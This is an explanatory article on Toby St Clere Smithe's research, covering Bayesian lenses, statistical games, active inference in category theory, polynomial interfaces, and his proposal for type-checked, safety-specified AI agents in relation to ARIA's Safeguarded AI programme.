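# Toby St Clere Smithe in applied category theory and categorical cybernetics

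## Smithe's path from neuroscience to applied category theory

Toby St Clere Smithe is a theoretical neuroscientist by training who works in applied category theory, a field that uses an abstract branch of mathematics to describe how systems in science and engineering are built from parts. He matters to a small circle of researchers mainly because of a 2020 paper showing that Bayesian belief updates combine according to a two-way pattern that other category theorists were already using to study games. He then began rebuilding active inference, a neuroscience theory of perception and action, in the same mathematics. The fullest account of how he came to this work is in the acknowledgements of his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2023).

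### Categories and composition

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow runs from A to B and another from B to C, the category must also contain their composite, an arrow from A to C. Composition has to obey two rules. In a chain of three arrows it makes no difference which pair one combines first, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when one composes it with another. Sets and the functions between them form a category. So do sets and stochastic channels, which are the arrows Smithe mostly works with. A stochastic channel takes a point of one set and returns a probability distribution over another, much as a conditional probability does. To compose a channel c from X to Y with a channel d from Y to Z, one sums over everything that could happen in between:

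(d ∘ c)(z | x) = Σ_y d(z | y) c(y | x)

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane wrote down the basic concepts of category theory in 1945 for use in topology, and they spread through much of pure mathematics over the following decades. The applied field is much younger, and its first major meeting under the name "Applied Category Theory" (ACT) took place in Leiden in 2018, the year Smithe came across the idea that shaped his thesis.

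A description is compositional when one can work out the description of a whole from the descriptions of its parts and how they connect. Category theorists make this idea precise with functors, which translate one category into another while preserving composition, so that translating a composite arrow gives the same result as translating its pieces and then composing them. Smithe's thesis concerns such a translation from statistical models to dynamical systems, including models of neural circuits. If the translation works, a researcher who knows the circuit for each piece of a model can get the circuit for the whole model without further work. The motivation was practical as well as philosophical, because Smithe had observed that neuroscientists typically derived the equations for hierarchical brain models from scratch each time, although the equations had a visibly repeating structure.

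His larger hope was that category theory would give scientists a shared, precise language. The thesis advocates this more than it demonstrates it, since its results concern one family of models. In *July 7*, the discussion thread Perrone (2020) opened for Smithe's talk at that year's ACT conference, a participant asked whether the aim was to scale up the complexity of agents. Smithe answered that he thought of it the other way round, as breaking big systems into pieces he could understand. He granted that some effects emerge only in the whole, but said a compositional approach at least alerts researchers to them.

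### What active inference claims

The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed what became the free-energy principle as a theory of how the cortex responds to its input, and later widened it into a theory of the whole brain. Active inference is the account of perception and action that goes with it. An agent has no direct access to the state of the world. It receives observations, and it carries a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states (and the agent's own actions) produce those observations. In principle Bayes' rule tells the agent how to work back from an observation to the probability of each hidden state. In practice the calculation requires a sum over every state the world might be in, which is usually out of reach. So the agent holds an approximate belief instead, and improves it by lowering a quantity that it can compute, the free energy:

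F = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x, y)] = KL(q(x) ‖ p(x | y)) − log p(y)

Here x is the hidden state, y is the observation, and p(x, y) is the probability that the generative model assigns to the two together. The agent's current belief about the state is q(x), and E_q is an average over states, weighted by that belief. The second form follows from the first by writing p(x, y) as p(x | y) p(y), where p(x | y) is the exact Bayesian posterior and p(y) is the total probability of the observation. Since p(y) does not depend on x, the term −log p(y) comes out of the average. This term is called surprise, and it is large when the observation is improbable under the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree. Because it is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise.

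For example, suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, and expects a wet pavement with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. It then sees a wet pavement. The total probability of that observation is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, so the surprise is −ln 0.41, or about 0.89. If the agent keeps its belief at 0.3, its free energy is about 1.16. If it moves to the exact Bayesian answer, 0.27/0.41 or about 0.66, its free energy drops to about 0.89, the lowest value any belief can give.

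Only a different observation could do that, and an agent can get one by acting. If its model makes certain observations likely (that its body is warm, say), the agent can act to bring them about. On this theory, goals are a kind of expectation, and the agent chooses between plans by comparing the free energy it expects from each. In *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, Tull, Kleiner and Smithe (2023) later redrew the scheme, from Bayesian updating to planning, in the diagrams that category theorists use for composite processes.

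Researchers still dispute how much the theory explains. Maxwell Ramstead, a philosopher who has written papers with both Friston and Smithe, acknowledged in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* of September 2026 that the free-energy principle has both zealous proponents and many detractors, and that in some respects it has yet to live up to the hype. Smithe's theorems about how free energies combine hold whether or not brains minimise them, though the dispute does affect how much they explain about brains.

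### From the cognitive map to open games

Smithe's earliest listed paper, from 2015, concerns the physics of polymers in confined spaces. At Oxford he joined the Department of Experimental Psychology, in a centre for theoretical neuroscience and artificial intelligence under Simon Stringer, and set out to explain the "cognitive map", the brain's internal model of how its surroundings are laid out. Little of that project remains in his thesis. He found that each research group had its own language and questions, with no reliable way to carry a concept from one group to another. In his slides for *Compositional Active Inference* (2021), he asked how models relate or plug together, and how researchers might stop reinventing the same concepts.

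The Quantum Group in Oxford's computer science department was applying category theory to language and cognition, and Smithe began going to lectures there. In 2018 he attended the group's workshop on open games. In the theory that Jules Hedges and others had developed, an open game is a fragment of a game that can connect to other fragments. Observations come in and actions go out, while payoffs travel in the opposite direction. Smithe realised that predictive coding, a prominent model of the cortex, had the same structure. One group of neurons represents a prediction about the input, another represents the error in that prediction, and the two signals travel in opposite directions.

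Two years later he matched the parts explicitly in the slides for his ACT 2020 talk, *Cyber Kittens or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2020). Prior beliefs correspond to a player's observations, predicted outcomes to the player's actions, and actual outcomes to the payoff. The component passes the belief update back to whatever came before it. By his own account, the formal version took him longer than it should have. Hedges and Brendan Fong were the first to take the idea seriously, and Fong told him about the Adjoint School, a training programme that the applied category theory community runs for newcomers.

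Smithe attended the school in 2019, in a group that included Fong, David Spivak, David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind and Bruno Gavranović. The group studied autopoiesis, the capacity of living things to maintain themselves. In *Behavioral Mereology*, a guest post on the group blog The n-Category Café, Smithe and Gavranović (2019) explained a paper by Fong, Myers and Spivak that uses behaviour alone to define what makes something part of a larger system. Every behaviour of a rabbit's heart arises from some behaviour of the rabbit, and several rabbit behaviours, such as fear and exertion, may produce the same heart behaviour. A behaviour of the heart and a behaviour of the legs are compatible if the rabbit can do something that includes both. The first determines the second if every rabbit behaviour that includes the first also includes the second. Smithe and Gavranović proposed that a self-maintaining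 system is a special kind of part that ensures its own compatibility with its surroundings. Smithe's later work on embodied agents also examines what a system does at its boundary, although the post contains no Bayesian inference.

At the end of that year, after a conversation with Hedges and Gavranović at SYCO 6, a symposium on compositional structures in Leicester, Smithe proved the decisive result that "Bayesian updates compose optically". The phrase became the title of a paper in June 2020. He first visited Glasgow at about the same time as the symposium, and in March 2020 he spoke to Friston's group about categorical active inference.

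### The name "categorical cybernetics"

Smithe used the phrase "categorical cybernetics" in the subtitle of his ACT 2020 talk, but Matteo Capucci credits Jules Hedges with coining it in 2019, after several years' work on compositional game theory (*A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, 2023). Hedges moved to Glasgow in 2020, and Capucci arrived at the same time to begin a PhD. Gavranović was already there, working on categorical machine learning in the Mathematically Structured Programming group at the University of Strathclyde.

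Hedges's own definition appears in the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), an update of the 2019 blog post in which he first proposed the term. He defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems and considers learning and strategic analysis closely related to control. He was aware that cybernetics had gone through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s and then collapsed as a field. The categorical version is based on a narrower technical observation, that several processes share a two-way form. In backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, information about errors flows backwards through the network. Hedges lists Bayesian inference, filtering and value iteration (a method for planning) among the other processes with this form.

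In his 2020 slides, Smithe defines a cybernetic system as anything that perceives and acts, with the brain as the archetype. His definition differs from Hedges's more in emphasis than in substance, and the difference reflects their original aims. Hedges wanted a common theory of control, learning and games, while Smithe wanted to explain why cortical circuits are bidirectional and roughly hierarchical.

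### Talks and joint papers

Funding from the Foundational Questions Institute, provided through the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley, let Smithe concentrate on the category theory of predictive coding and approximate inference. By May 2021 he listed both Topos and Oxford as his affiliations. His paper for that summer's ACT conference, *Polynomial Life* (2021), addressed how systems that perform such inference have bodies. In March 2022 he spoke at the Topos Institute's Berkeley seminar. The table lists his main talks, using the titles of his conference papers for ACT 2021, 2022 and 2023.

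| Date | Venue | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2020 | ACT 2020, online | *Cyber Kittens* | Perceiving and acting systems as games of inference |
| 12 May 2021 | Topos Institute summit | *Compositional Active Inference* | Composition as a route to the right abstractions |
| 2021 | ACT 2021 | *Polynomial Life* | Adaptive systems with bodies and boundaries |
| 7 March 2022 | Topos Institute, Berkeley seminar | *Categories by proxy and the limits of Para* | A new way to give arrows adjustable parameters |
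| 2022 | ACT 2022 | *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* | Dynamical systems that interact with their surroundings |
| 2023 | ACT 2023 | *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* | Loss functions for approximate inference |

He also spoke at the MIT Categories Seminar in August 2020 and at the philosopher David Corfield's seminar in June 2023. In *active inference and category theory*, part of his online notes, Corfield gives Smithe as his example of someone who combines the two subjects.

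Most of Smithe's technical papers have no co-author. The joint ones fall on both sides of the line between category theory and active inference:

- *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), with Friston, Ramstead and a large group of colleagues, is a programme for building artificial intelligence on active inference.
- *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (2023), with Dylan Braithwaite and Hedges, concerns how the Bayesian inverse of a process follows from the inverses of its parts.
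- *Active Inference in String Diagrams* (2023), with Sean Tull and Johannes Kleiner, is the diagrammatic account of active inference; Tull presented the work in progress at the Berkeley seminar in September 2022.
- *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024), with Mahault Albarracin, Friston, Ramstead and others, combines active inference, category theory and Husserl's phenomenology in an account of how agents come to share goals.
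- *AutoBayes* (2025), with Marco Perin, is a framework for building statistical models and their approximate inverses out of components.

### Glasgow and VERSES

By the time he finished the thesis, Smithe was living in Glasgow, near the Strathclyde group, and had joined VERSES, a company that builds software based on ideas from active inference. Friston is its chief scientist. Smithe's 2023 paper with Tull and Kleiner lists him at both Topos and VERSES. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) lists only the VERSES Research Lab as his affiliation.

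The mathematician John Baez's blog post *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) names Smithe and Perin as VERSES hires working on compositional tools for approximate Bayesian inference. In a comment on 24 February 2025, Smithe confirmed that the work had begun in his doctorate and continued on the grant through Topos, and that VERSES now funded it. He called the arrangement "paracademic". He judged whether someone was inside academia by whether they had access to eduroam, the Wi-Fi network that universities share, and he no longer did. He still spent a good deal of time at Strathclyde with Hedges and Neil Ghani.

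A month later, in *AutoBayes*, Smithe and Perin (2025) both gave VERSES Research Lab as their affiliation, and March 2025 is the last confirmed date for Smithe's post there. *AutoBayes* is the newest entry in the CSAuthors bibliography *Toby St Clere Smithe*. In the paper, Smithe and Perin try to turn the theory into a method for people who build statistical models. Their central observation is that exact Bayesian inference and the usual loss functions for approximate inference, including free energy, obey a chain rule like the one behind backpropagation. A modeller can therefore attach a loss to each component and optimise the components locally.

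## Bayesian lenses and their place in categorical cybernetics

The theorem Smithe proved at the end of 2019 uses a device that computer scientists had invented for databases. A lens pairs a forward map, which reads some part of a record, with a backward map, which takes the old record and a new value for that part and returns the updated record. If x is the record and v the new value, the forward map gives f(x) and the backward map gives f♯(x, v). To attach a second lens g after f, one runs the forward maps in order and the backward maps in reverse:

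(x, v) ↦ f♯(x, g♯(f(x), v))

The backward map of g depends on f(x), the forward output of f. Backpropagation and open games share this two-way form.

### Beliefs that travel backwards

In a Bayesian lens the forward map is a stochastic channel c from X to Y, which predicts an observation from a hidden cause. The backward map c† goes from an observation to a distribution over causes. It cannot do this from the observation alone, because Bayes' rule also needs a prior π:

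c†_π(x | y) = c(y | x) π(x) / ρ(y), where ρ(y) = Σ_x c(y | x) π(x)

The distribution ρ is the pushed-forward prior, which is what someone who believes π should expect to observe. So c† is a family of channels, one for each prior, and the prior plays the role that the old record played in the database.

In a well-behaved database, writing the same value twice has the same effect as writing it once. Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, points out that Bayesian lenses break this law, because an update mixes the observation with the prior instead of overwriting the prior. Suppose a pump is faulty with probability 0.2, and that a faulty pump overheats with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.2. A technician who finds the pump overheating should raise the probability of a fault to about 0.53, and a second, independent finding of overheating should raise it to about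 0.84.

Now add a warning light, a channel d from Y to Z. The light comes on with probability 0.8 if the pump overheats and 0.1 if it does not. The technician sees only the light. The theorem tells her how to get from the light to the fault using the separate inverses of c and d:

(d ∘ c)†_π = c†_π ∘ d†_ρ

One first inverts d at the pushed-forward prior ρ, and then inverts c at the original prior π. This is the lens rule for backward maps, and it is the meaning of "Bayesian updates compose optically" (lenses belong to a wider family called optics). For finite sets the proof takes one line:

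Σ_y [c(y | x) π(x) / ρ(y)] · [d(z | y) ρ(y) / P(z)] = π(x) Σ_y c(y | x) d(z | y) / P(z)

The factor ρ(y) cancels, leaving Bayes' rule for the whole chain. This factor would not cancel if d were inverted at any other prior.

In the example, the pump overheats with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. If the light is on, the probability of overheating is 0.272/0.338, or about 0.805. The probability of a fault is about 0.529 if the pump is overheating and 0.030 if it is not, so the stepwise calculation gives 0.805 × 0.529 + 0.195 × 0.030, or about 0.432. The direct calculation uses the probability that the light comes on, which is 0.73 for a faulty pump and 0.24 for a sound one, and gives 0.146/0.338, again about 0.432. A technician who inverted the light with an even prior on overheating, instead of 0.34, would get 0.474.

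With this theorem, a modeller can invert a long chain one stage at a time. The inversion can still take a lot of computation, because computing ρ at each stage means summing over the states of the stage before. The theorem applies to processes composed in sequence, but Smithe and Perin note that when two lenses are composed in parallel, each backward map receives only its own marginal of a joint prior. If two pumps tend to fail together, for example, evidence about one should change the belief about the other, and lenses composed in parallel lose that connection.

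### Observations with probability zero

Bayes' rule is undefined for an observation to which the prior gives probability zero, because it would require dividing by zero. Two modellers can choose different posteriors for such an observation and both have a legitimate inverse. Smithe therefore stated the theorem "up to almost-equality", ignoring cases that the prior excludes. He also remarked that this amounts to plain equality for finitely supported probability, but that is true only when every outcome has positive probability.

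*The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe, 2023) removed the ambiguity. The paper merges Smithe's 2020 preprint with a later one by Dylan Braithwaite and Hedges. It introduces dependent Bayesian lenses, in which the backward map accepts only observations that are possible under the current prior, so the permitted inputs depend on the prior. With this restriction, each channel has exactly one inverse at each prior, and the mapping from channels to lenses becomes a functor in the strict sense.

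Kenta Cho and Bart Jacobs had already achieved exactness by fixing a distribution on every object in advance. Braithwaite and colleagues object that this rules out thinking of updating as a process that turns observations into new beliefs, because the new belief is already part of the channel's description. Their own method assumes that every distribution has a well-defined support, which holds for finite sets and Gaussian channels but is a strong assumption in general measure theory.

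Their example is a standard problem, learning the transition probabilities of a Markov chain from a sequence of observed states. They build the forward model from an initial distribution, the transition matrix, copying and deleting. The inverse of deleting returns the prior. The inverse of copying accepts only matching pairs, since a copier can never output two different values. Only the inverse of the transition matrix takes any work to find, and the same inverse is used at every step. Attaching a noisy sensor to each state turns the example into a hidden Markov model, and the composition rule shows how to extend the solution. They suggest that a programming language built this way could reject impossible observations before a program runs, but they did not build one.

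### Statistical games

In practice the backward map is usually an approximation, and a modeller needs a way to judge its quality. Smithe introduced the statistical game for this purpose. It is a Bayesian lens with a loss that depends on the prior and the observation. The name comes from compositional game theory, in which a player's success also depends on the surroundings. In the version in *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe 2023), the loss of a composite is the loss of the second lens plus the loss of the first, averaged over what the second lens infers about the middle variable.

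The best-behaved loss is the relative entropy between the approximate posterior and the exact one. Suppose the technician works by rules of thumb. When the light comes on, she gives overheating a probability of 0.7 instead of the exact 0.805, and when she finds overheating, she gives a fault a probability of 0.6 instead of the exact 0.529. The first error has a relative entropy of about 0.031 and the second about 0.010. The second error is weighted by 0.7, the probability she gives to overheating, so the total is 0.031 + 0.7 × 0.010, or about 0.038. This is the chain rule for relative entropy, and it is exact as long as one keeps track of both the fault and the overheating.

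The rule fails if one discards the overheating and looks only at her belief about the fault. Her two mistakes almost cancel, so her final probability is 0.429 and the correct one is 0.432, a divergence of about 0.00002. Ordinary composition of channels also discards the middle variable. Smithe therefore introduced "copy-composition", which keeps a copy of that variable, and proved that Bayesian updates still follow the lens pattern under this composition.

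With maximum likelihood, by contrast, the losses of the parts do not add up to the loss of the whole. The loss is the surprise at the observation, −log P(z), which for the warning light is −ln 0.338, or about 1.08. Adding the losses of the two parts gives 1.08 plus the expected surprise at the overheating, about 0.95, for a total of 2.03. The sum is larger because it includes the overheating, which nobody observed, while the loss of the whole model covers only the light. Category theorists call such an assignment lax, meaning that the parts and the whole differ but are related by an exact correction. Free energy is relative entropy plus surprise, so it composes laxly as well.

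The laxness matters when optimising a large model piece by piece. Tull and colleagues addressed it the same summer by defining a free energy for open models (models that still have inputs). They proved that a system can lower its overall free energy by lowering it within each component. They also used their diagrams to derive the standard free-energy formula for active inference, whose usual justification they regard as more heuristic.

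Two years later Smithe and Perin wrote that the earlier definitions of a statistical game lacked the right compositional structure. They therefore split free energy into an energy, which adds up along a chain, and an entropy, which follows the chain rule. They also leave the prior term out of each component and treat the prior as a component of its own, so that it counts only once. With exact inverses, the contributions of prior, pump and light then add up to the correct total of 1.08. Training such a model by gradient descent is still a problem, because changing the parameters of one component also changes the priors or posteriors that its neighbours receive. The separate gradients therefore do not in general make up the gradient of the whole. Smithe and Perin leave this problem to the implementation, which they deferred to future work.

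### Two-way circuits in the cortex

Smithe's thesis is about translating statistical models into neural circuits. The translation starts from free energy games. Smithe stated the central case as a theorem in the slides for *Polynomial Life and the Structure of Adaptive Systems* (2021). If the channels have independent Gaussian noise and the posteriors have small variance (the Laplace approximation), each game yields a dynamical system, and composite games yield composite systems.

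A single stage with one variable at each level shows where the circuit comes from. Let x be the current estimate of the cause, m its prior mean, g(x) the predicted observation and y the actual one, with prior variance s² and observation variance t². Up to a constant, the energy is

E = (y − g(x))² / 2t² + (x − m)² / 2s²

and moving x downhill changes it in proportion to

g′(x) (y − g(x)) / t² − (x − m) / s²

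Such a circuit needs a component to hold the estimate and one to hold each of the two errors, with each error divided by its variance. In a stack of such stages, m is the prediction from the level above. Smithe's wiring diagram has these parts, as do the two-way circuits of predictive coding.

This is a mathematical account of a model, and Smithe did no experiments on brains. As evidence from neuroscience, the slides show a published diagram of cortical circuits by Bastos and colleagues beside the lens diagram, with the comment that the two seem to match. The match is weak evidence that the cortex performs Bayesian inference, because many other processes have the same two-way form. Braithwaite and colleagues expect the lens structure to help unify predictive coding with backpropagation. If it does, a neuroscientist could not tell from two-way wiring alone which of the two a circuit implements.

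### Parameters and players

The Strathclyde group used a different construction to model agents. An optic generalises a lens by letting the forward map store private information, which the backward map later uses together with the environment's response. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues gave each optic a second pair of ports, one where a parameter enters and one where feedback about it leaves. In a neural network, the parameter p is the weights and the feedback is their gradient ∇p. Gradient descent is a lens that attaches to these ports and replaces p with p − α∇p for some step size α.

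In a game, the parameter is a strategy that a player chooses. Capucci and colleagues describe the player by a selection relation, a rule for which choices count as good given their consequences. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to cooperate or defect. With two players who each maximise their own payoff, the only solution is for both to defect. If a single player controls both decisions and maximises the sum of the payoffs, the solution is for both to cooperate. The game is the same in both cases, and only what is attached to the parameter ports has changed. Earlier versions of open games did not separate agents from decisions, which made it awkward to describe one agent who makes several decisions.

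Nothing in a plain Bayesian lens makes a choice, since the prior comes from the component before it and Bayes' rule determines what it sends back. In *Compositional Active Inference I*, Smithe adds parameters with the same construction that the Strathclyde group uses, but his system holds beliefs about them. The backward map takes a joint prior over parameters and causes and returns an updated belief about both, so learning is also a form of inference. In 2021 he expected an "elegant connection" between Bayesian open games and statistical games with goals, but he had not proved one.

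The 2020 preprint used optics. In 2022, Smithe wrote that optics put forward and backward maps on an equal footing, but lose the explicit dependence of one on the other and need more complex machinery. That dependence is essential to Bayesian updating, because the inverse depends on the prior. "Dependent optics" combine the advantages of lenses and optics but require the tools of both, so he chose lenses for their relative simplicity.

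Researchers in the field treat the two approaches as branches of one programme. In *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) list deep learning, variational learning and game theory as its existing applications, and add reinforcement learning. For variational learning, which covers Bayesian inference and related methods, they cite Smithe's thesis and his paper with Braithwaite and Hedges. In their background section, they also credit the thesis for the definition of an "externally parametrised" morphism, where the parameter selects a whole map from outside instead of entering as an additional input. Smithe's prior-dependent inverses are of this kind.

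Papers from 2026 show less influence from Smithe's work. *Categories of tagged lenses* lists *Cyber Kittens* in its bibliography. *Bayesian Filters via the Stochastic Category* mentions the lens approach, with inverses indexed by the prior, as another way to study how Bayesian inversion composes. It instead extends Cho and Jacobs's definition of the inverse, and its coherence theorem concerns successive observations, where the posterior from the first becomes the prior for the second.

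### What Smithe found wrong with the 2020 version

Smithe opened his talk at ACT 2021 by listing problems with the work he had presented a year before. He found its notions of action and dynamics unsatisfactory, which was a serious gap in a theory of systems that perceive and act. He also thought it had "too much generality in the wrong places", and he offered a simpler definition of a statistical game, in which the context consists of a prior and a channel that supplies the environment's response. He mentioned some technical issues without listing them. Finally, the framework had no good way to describe interacting systems, so he turned to polynomial functors, which Spivak had been advocating as a language for systems that interact and can change their shape.

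## Polynomial interfaces and structured active inference

A component with a lens interface draws its outputs from one fixed set and its inputs from another, and it has to accept every input in every state. The inputs a body can receive, however, change with its configuration. Smithe gives the examples of a hedgehog that rolls into a ball, shielding its belly from most of what could touch it, and a person who receives different sense data with closed eyes than with open ones. The polynomial functors that Spivak advocated can describe such changes, and Smithe told his audience at ACT 2021 that his own work amounted to "trying to breathe life into polynomials".

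A polynomial interface specifies a system's possible outputs and the set of inputs permitted for each one. It is written as a sum with one term per output, where an output that permits three inputs contributes y³ and an output that permits one contributes y. An eye that can receive any of a hundred images when open, but only darkness when shut, has the interface y¹⁰⁰ + y. Lens interfaces are the special case in which every exponent is the same, such as y³ + y³ = 2y³.

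Maps between polynomials, like lenses, go in two directions. A map from p to q sends each output of p to an output of q, and sends each input that q permits at that output back to an input that p permits. Smithe uses such a map as a wiring diagram for placing a system with interface p inside one with interface q.

### From bodies to systems that control lenses

*Polynomial Life* treats a system's outputs as the configurations of its body and its inputs as the signals that can reach it in each configuration. The system acts by changing its configuration. It has an internal model of everything at its boundary, including its own configuration, so it can act by sampling from its own predictions. Strong prior beliefs serve as goals, but they must not be too strong. An animal completely certain of its temperature would ignore all evidence, and its movements would no longer depend on how warm it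 really was. Smithe also thought that polynomials could make the Markov blanket precise and clear up much of the confusion about it. He sketched biological examples, such as temperature control, but did not simulate them.

Smithe spent much of the next two years on the dynamics. In *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) he related statistical games to the dynamical systems that play them. In his thesis he called the systems he needed "cilia", after the ciliary muscles that focus the eye. A cilium is a dynamical system that outputs a lens at each moment. In a predictive coding circuit, the state is the current estimate of the cause, and the backward map of the lens gives a belief centred on that estimate. These systems perceive but do not plan. In his last chapter, which includes the heading "What is the type of a plan?", Smithe made action and planning the first priority for extending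 statistical games.

*Animating categories* (Smithe, 2023) described the general construction behind cilia. For any two interfaces q and r, there is an interface [q, r] whose outputs are the wirings from q to r. A system on [q, r] emits a wiring at each moment, so the connection between q and r can change as the system's state changes. Because wirings compose, the systems that emit them also compose. Animating a category means replacing its fixed arrows with such systems. Smithe told other category theorists that he wrote the article mainly to make predictive coding easier to explain in a follow-up, but he soon used the same construction for agents.

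### An agent as a model and a controller

Standard active inference has no agreed way to model someone who gets on a bicycle or starts to drive a car. The usual models fix the sets of observations and actions in advance, but getting on a bicycle changes both. Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* begins with this problem. His solution combines polynomial interfaces with categorical systems theory, a general account of interacting systems for which he cites a book by David Jaz Myers.

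The generative model stands in for the world, so its interface p has the agent's actions as inputs and the agent's observations as outputs. In *Polynomial Life*, the inputs were sensations. The model consists of a set S of hidden states, a function that gives each state an observation, and a stochastic channel that takes a state and an action permitted in that state and returns the next state. The observation function has to be deterministic because the observation determines which actions the agent may take. Smithe handles noisy sensors by making the observation part of the state.

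A model needs a controller to supply actions. The controller's interface is the dual of p, written [p, y], where y is the trivial interface of a closed system. An output of the dual specifies one permitted action for each possible observation, and an input is the observation that actually occurs. The number of outputs is therefore the product of the exponents in p.

If a lift senses whether its doors are closed or open, and can go up, go down or stay in either case, its interface is 2y³. A controller has 3 × 3 = 9 observation-to-action rules to choose from and two possible observations to receive, so the dual is 9y². Six of the nine rules move the lift while its doors are open. If open doors permit only staying, the interface becomes y³ + y and the dual becomes 3y², because only 3 × 1 = 3 rules remain and a programmer can no longer write down those six dangerous ones.

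Smithe's policies are "typed" in the sense that a plan can include only actions the interface permits at each point. A checker can reject an invalid plan without carrying it out, just as a compiler for a typed programming language can reject a program that multiplies a number by a word without running it. In standard active inference, any sequence of actions counts as a policy. The restriction is stronger when the interface comes from a category, with objects as places and arrows as routes out of them. A plan is then valid only if each route starts where the previous one ended.

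In his Definition A1, an agent with interface p and state space S is a generative model on p together with a controller on [p, y] whose states are probability distributions over S. The controller's output map is the agent's policy, and its update map performs inference. When the sets of observations and actions are fixed, the controller amounts to two functions that each take a belief and an observation. One returns an action, and the other returns a new belief. These are the parts of a classical active inference agent.

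Definition A1 specifies the types of an agent's parts but not how well they must work. It does not require the controller to minimise expected free energy. A controller that always keeps the lift on the ground floor and never revises its beliefs still counts as an agent.

### Computer interfaces and manager agents

Smithe's example of a computer interface is a calculator. Addition and multiplication take two arguments, negation takes one, and each real number is a constant that takes none, which gives

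p = {+, ×}y² + {−}y + ℝ

Substituting a set X for y gives all the well-formed expressions with arguments from X. If X has two members, there are 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 of them besides the constants. The calculator accepts any of these expressions and outputs a number. An agent attached to it cannot ask for the product of a single number, because no such input exists. Smithe proposes the same treatment for application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of commands through which one program uses another. When commands return different kinds of output, he uses a separate polynomial for each kind.

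The manager agent uses the interfaces [q, p] from *Animating categories*. Suppose two heating units each control the temperature of one room, and a manager oversees the building. On the model side, the manager turns a high-level action, such as warming the building, into an action for each unit, and combines the units' predicted room temperatures into a prediction for the whole building. On the controller side, the manager passes each unit an observation, and the unit's own policy responds with an action. The manager then uses these actions and its high-level observation to infer the building's state and choose what to do next.

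From outside, the three agents have a single interface for the building, and their communication with each other is hidden. Smithe notes that the composition can in principle be automated and works for any number of levels. One special case is deep active inference, in which the predictions at one level act as control inputs to the level below. He also describes "meta-agents", whose actions change an agent's structure, including its interface. Meta-agents are his answer to the bicycle problem, although he gives only their form and does not build one.

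### The safety argument

Smithe considers structured active inference a step towards safe artificial agents. His reasoning depends on three claims, some of which he supports better than others.

One claim is that policies can be type-checked before an agent acts. The lift example supports this but also shows the limits of the check. Whoever writes the interface has to know in advance that moving with open doors is dangerous. The door sensor also has to work, because if it reports that open doors are closed, all three actions pass the check. With an API, a correctly typed command can still delete the wrong file. A meta-agent that changes its own interface would need a new check after each change.

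He also claims that goals and constraints can be written as formal predicates, statements that are true or false of a system (or true to some degree). The idea comes from categorical logic, which has rules for carrying predicates along when systems are connected. The only predicates he gives in Appendix B.5 are an agent's priors over its hidden states. A requirement such as "the lift never moves with its doors open" needs a richer logic that can refer to time. Smithe expects such logics to exist, and leaves it to interested readers to translate Bart Jacobs's textbook on categorical logic into the language of systems. He mentions a precedent for judging constraints in context, Spivak's result that one can compute the fixed points of a composite dynamical system from those of its components and the way they interact.

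The remaining claim is that a manager can pass formal specifications down to the lower-level agents that carry them out. For this to make the whole system safe, someone would have to prove that the building meets its specification whenever each unit meets its own. Smithe does not prove this, and his construction guarantees only that the messages between manager and units have the right types.

If all three claims held, an engineer could withhold a goal from an agent until someone had certified, within stated bounds, that it was safe to pursue. Smithe cites the founding thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme and the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for this idea. David "davidad" Dalrymple wrote the thesis and is the paper's first author, and he had joined some of the Adjoint School group's discussions of autopoiesis in 2019. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds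 the programme, whose theorists work on proof certificates, which verify that a controller combined with a world model satisfies a specification.

Smithe's agent has almost the same structure, but its generative model is the agent's own representation of the world. He distinguishes this model from the "generative process", which produces the agent's observations. A proof about the controller and the model applies to the world only if the model is accurate enough. Type-checking cannot show that the model is accurate enough or that the goal is good.

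*Structured Active Inference* is an extended abstract with appendices that reports no implementation or experiment. In notes for a talk that Smithe gave on it in August 2024, a reader named Andrius liked the idea that a polynomial lists several contexts, but objected that no real-world example drives the theory. Smithe had promised that a full expository paper would "follow soon", but the CSAuthors bibliography *Toby St Clere Smithe*, which runs to 2025, lists the extended abstract but not a longer version.

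### ARIA's programme without Smithe

Smithe is not among the leaders of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists, but he could have contributed to one, since ARIA names only project leaders. The leaders include several people close to his work. Myers, at Topos Research UK, leads a project on "double categorical systems theory", Capucci leads one on a logic for specification languages, and Corfield leads one on philosophical applied category theory. Judging by their titles, the first two projects address the logic of systems that Smithe left undeveloped in Appendix B.5. According to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a post on The n-Category Café, ARIA provides most of the funding for the Topos Institute's British branch.

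The programme has since moved away from the kind of agent Smithe had in mind. ARIA had planned to give £18m to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning side, and to test a "gatekeeper AI" in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. It cancelled the machine-learning part and redirected the applications to cybersecurity. ARIA said that frontier AI had advanced faster than it projected, and that a broader mathematical toolkit would now do more good than specialised AI systems. It revised the programme's thesis in May 2026, and is funding eight projects with £22m to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

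Software is an easier setting for formal methods than the one Smithe wrote about, because it has exact rules that a prover can use as its model. An agent in a building or on a road has to learn a model that may be wrong.

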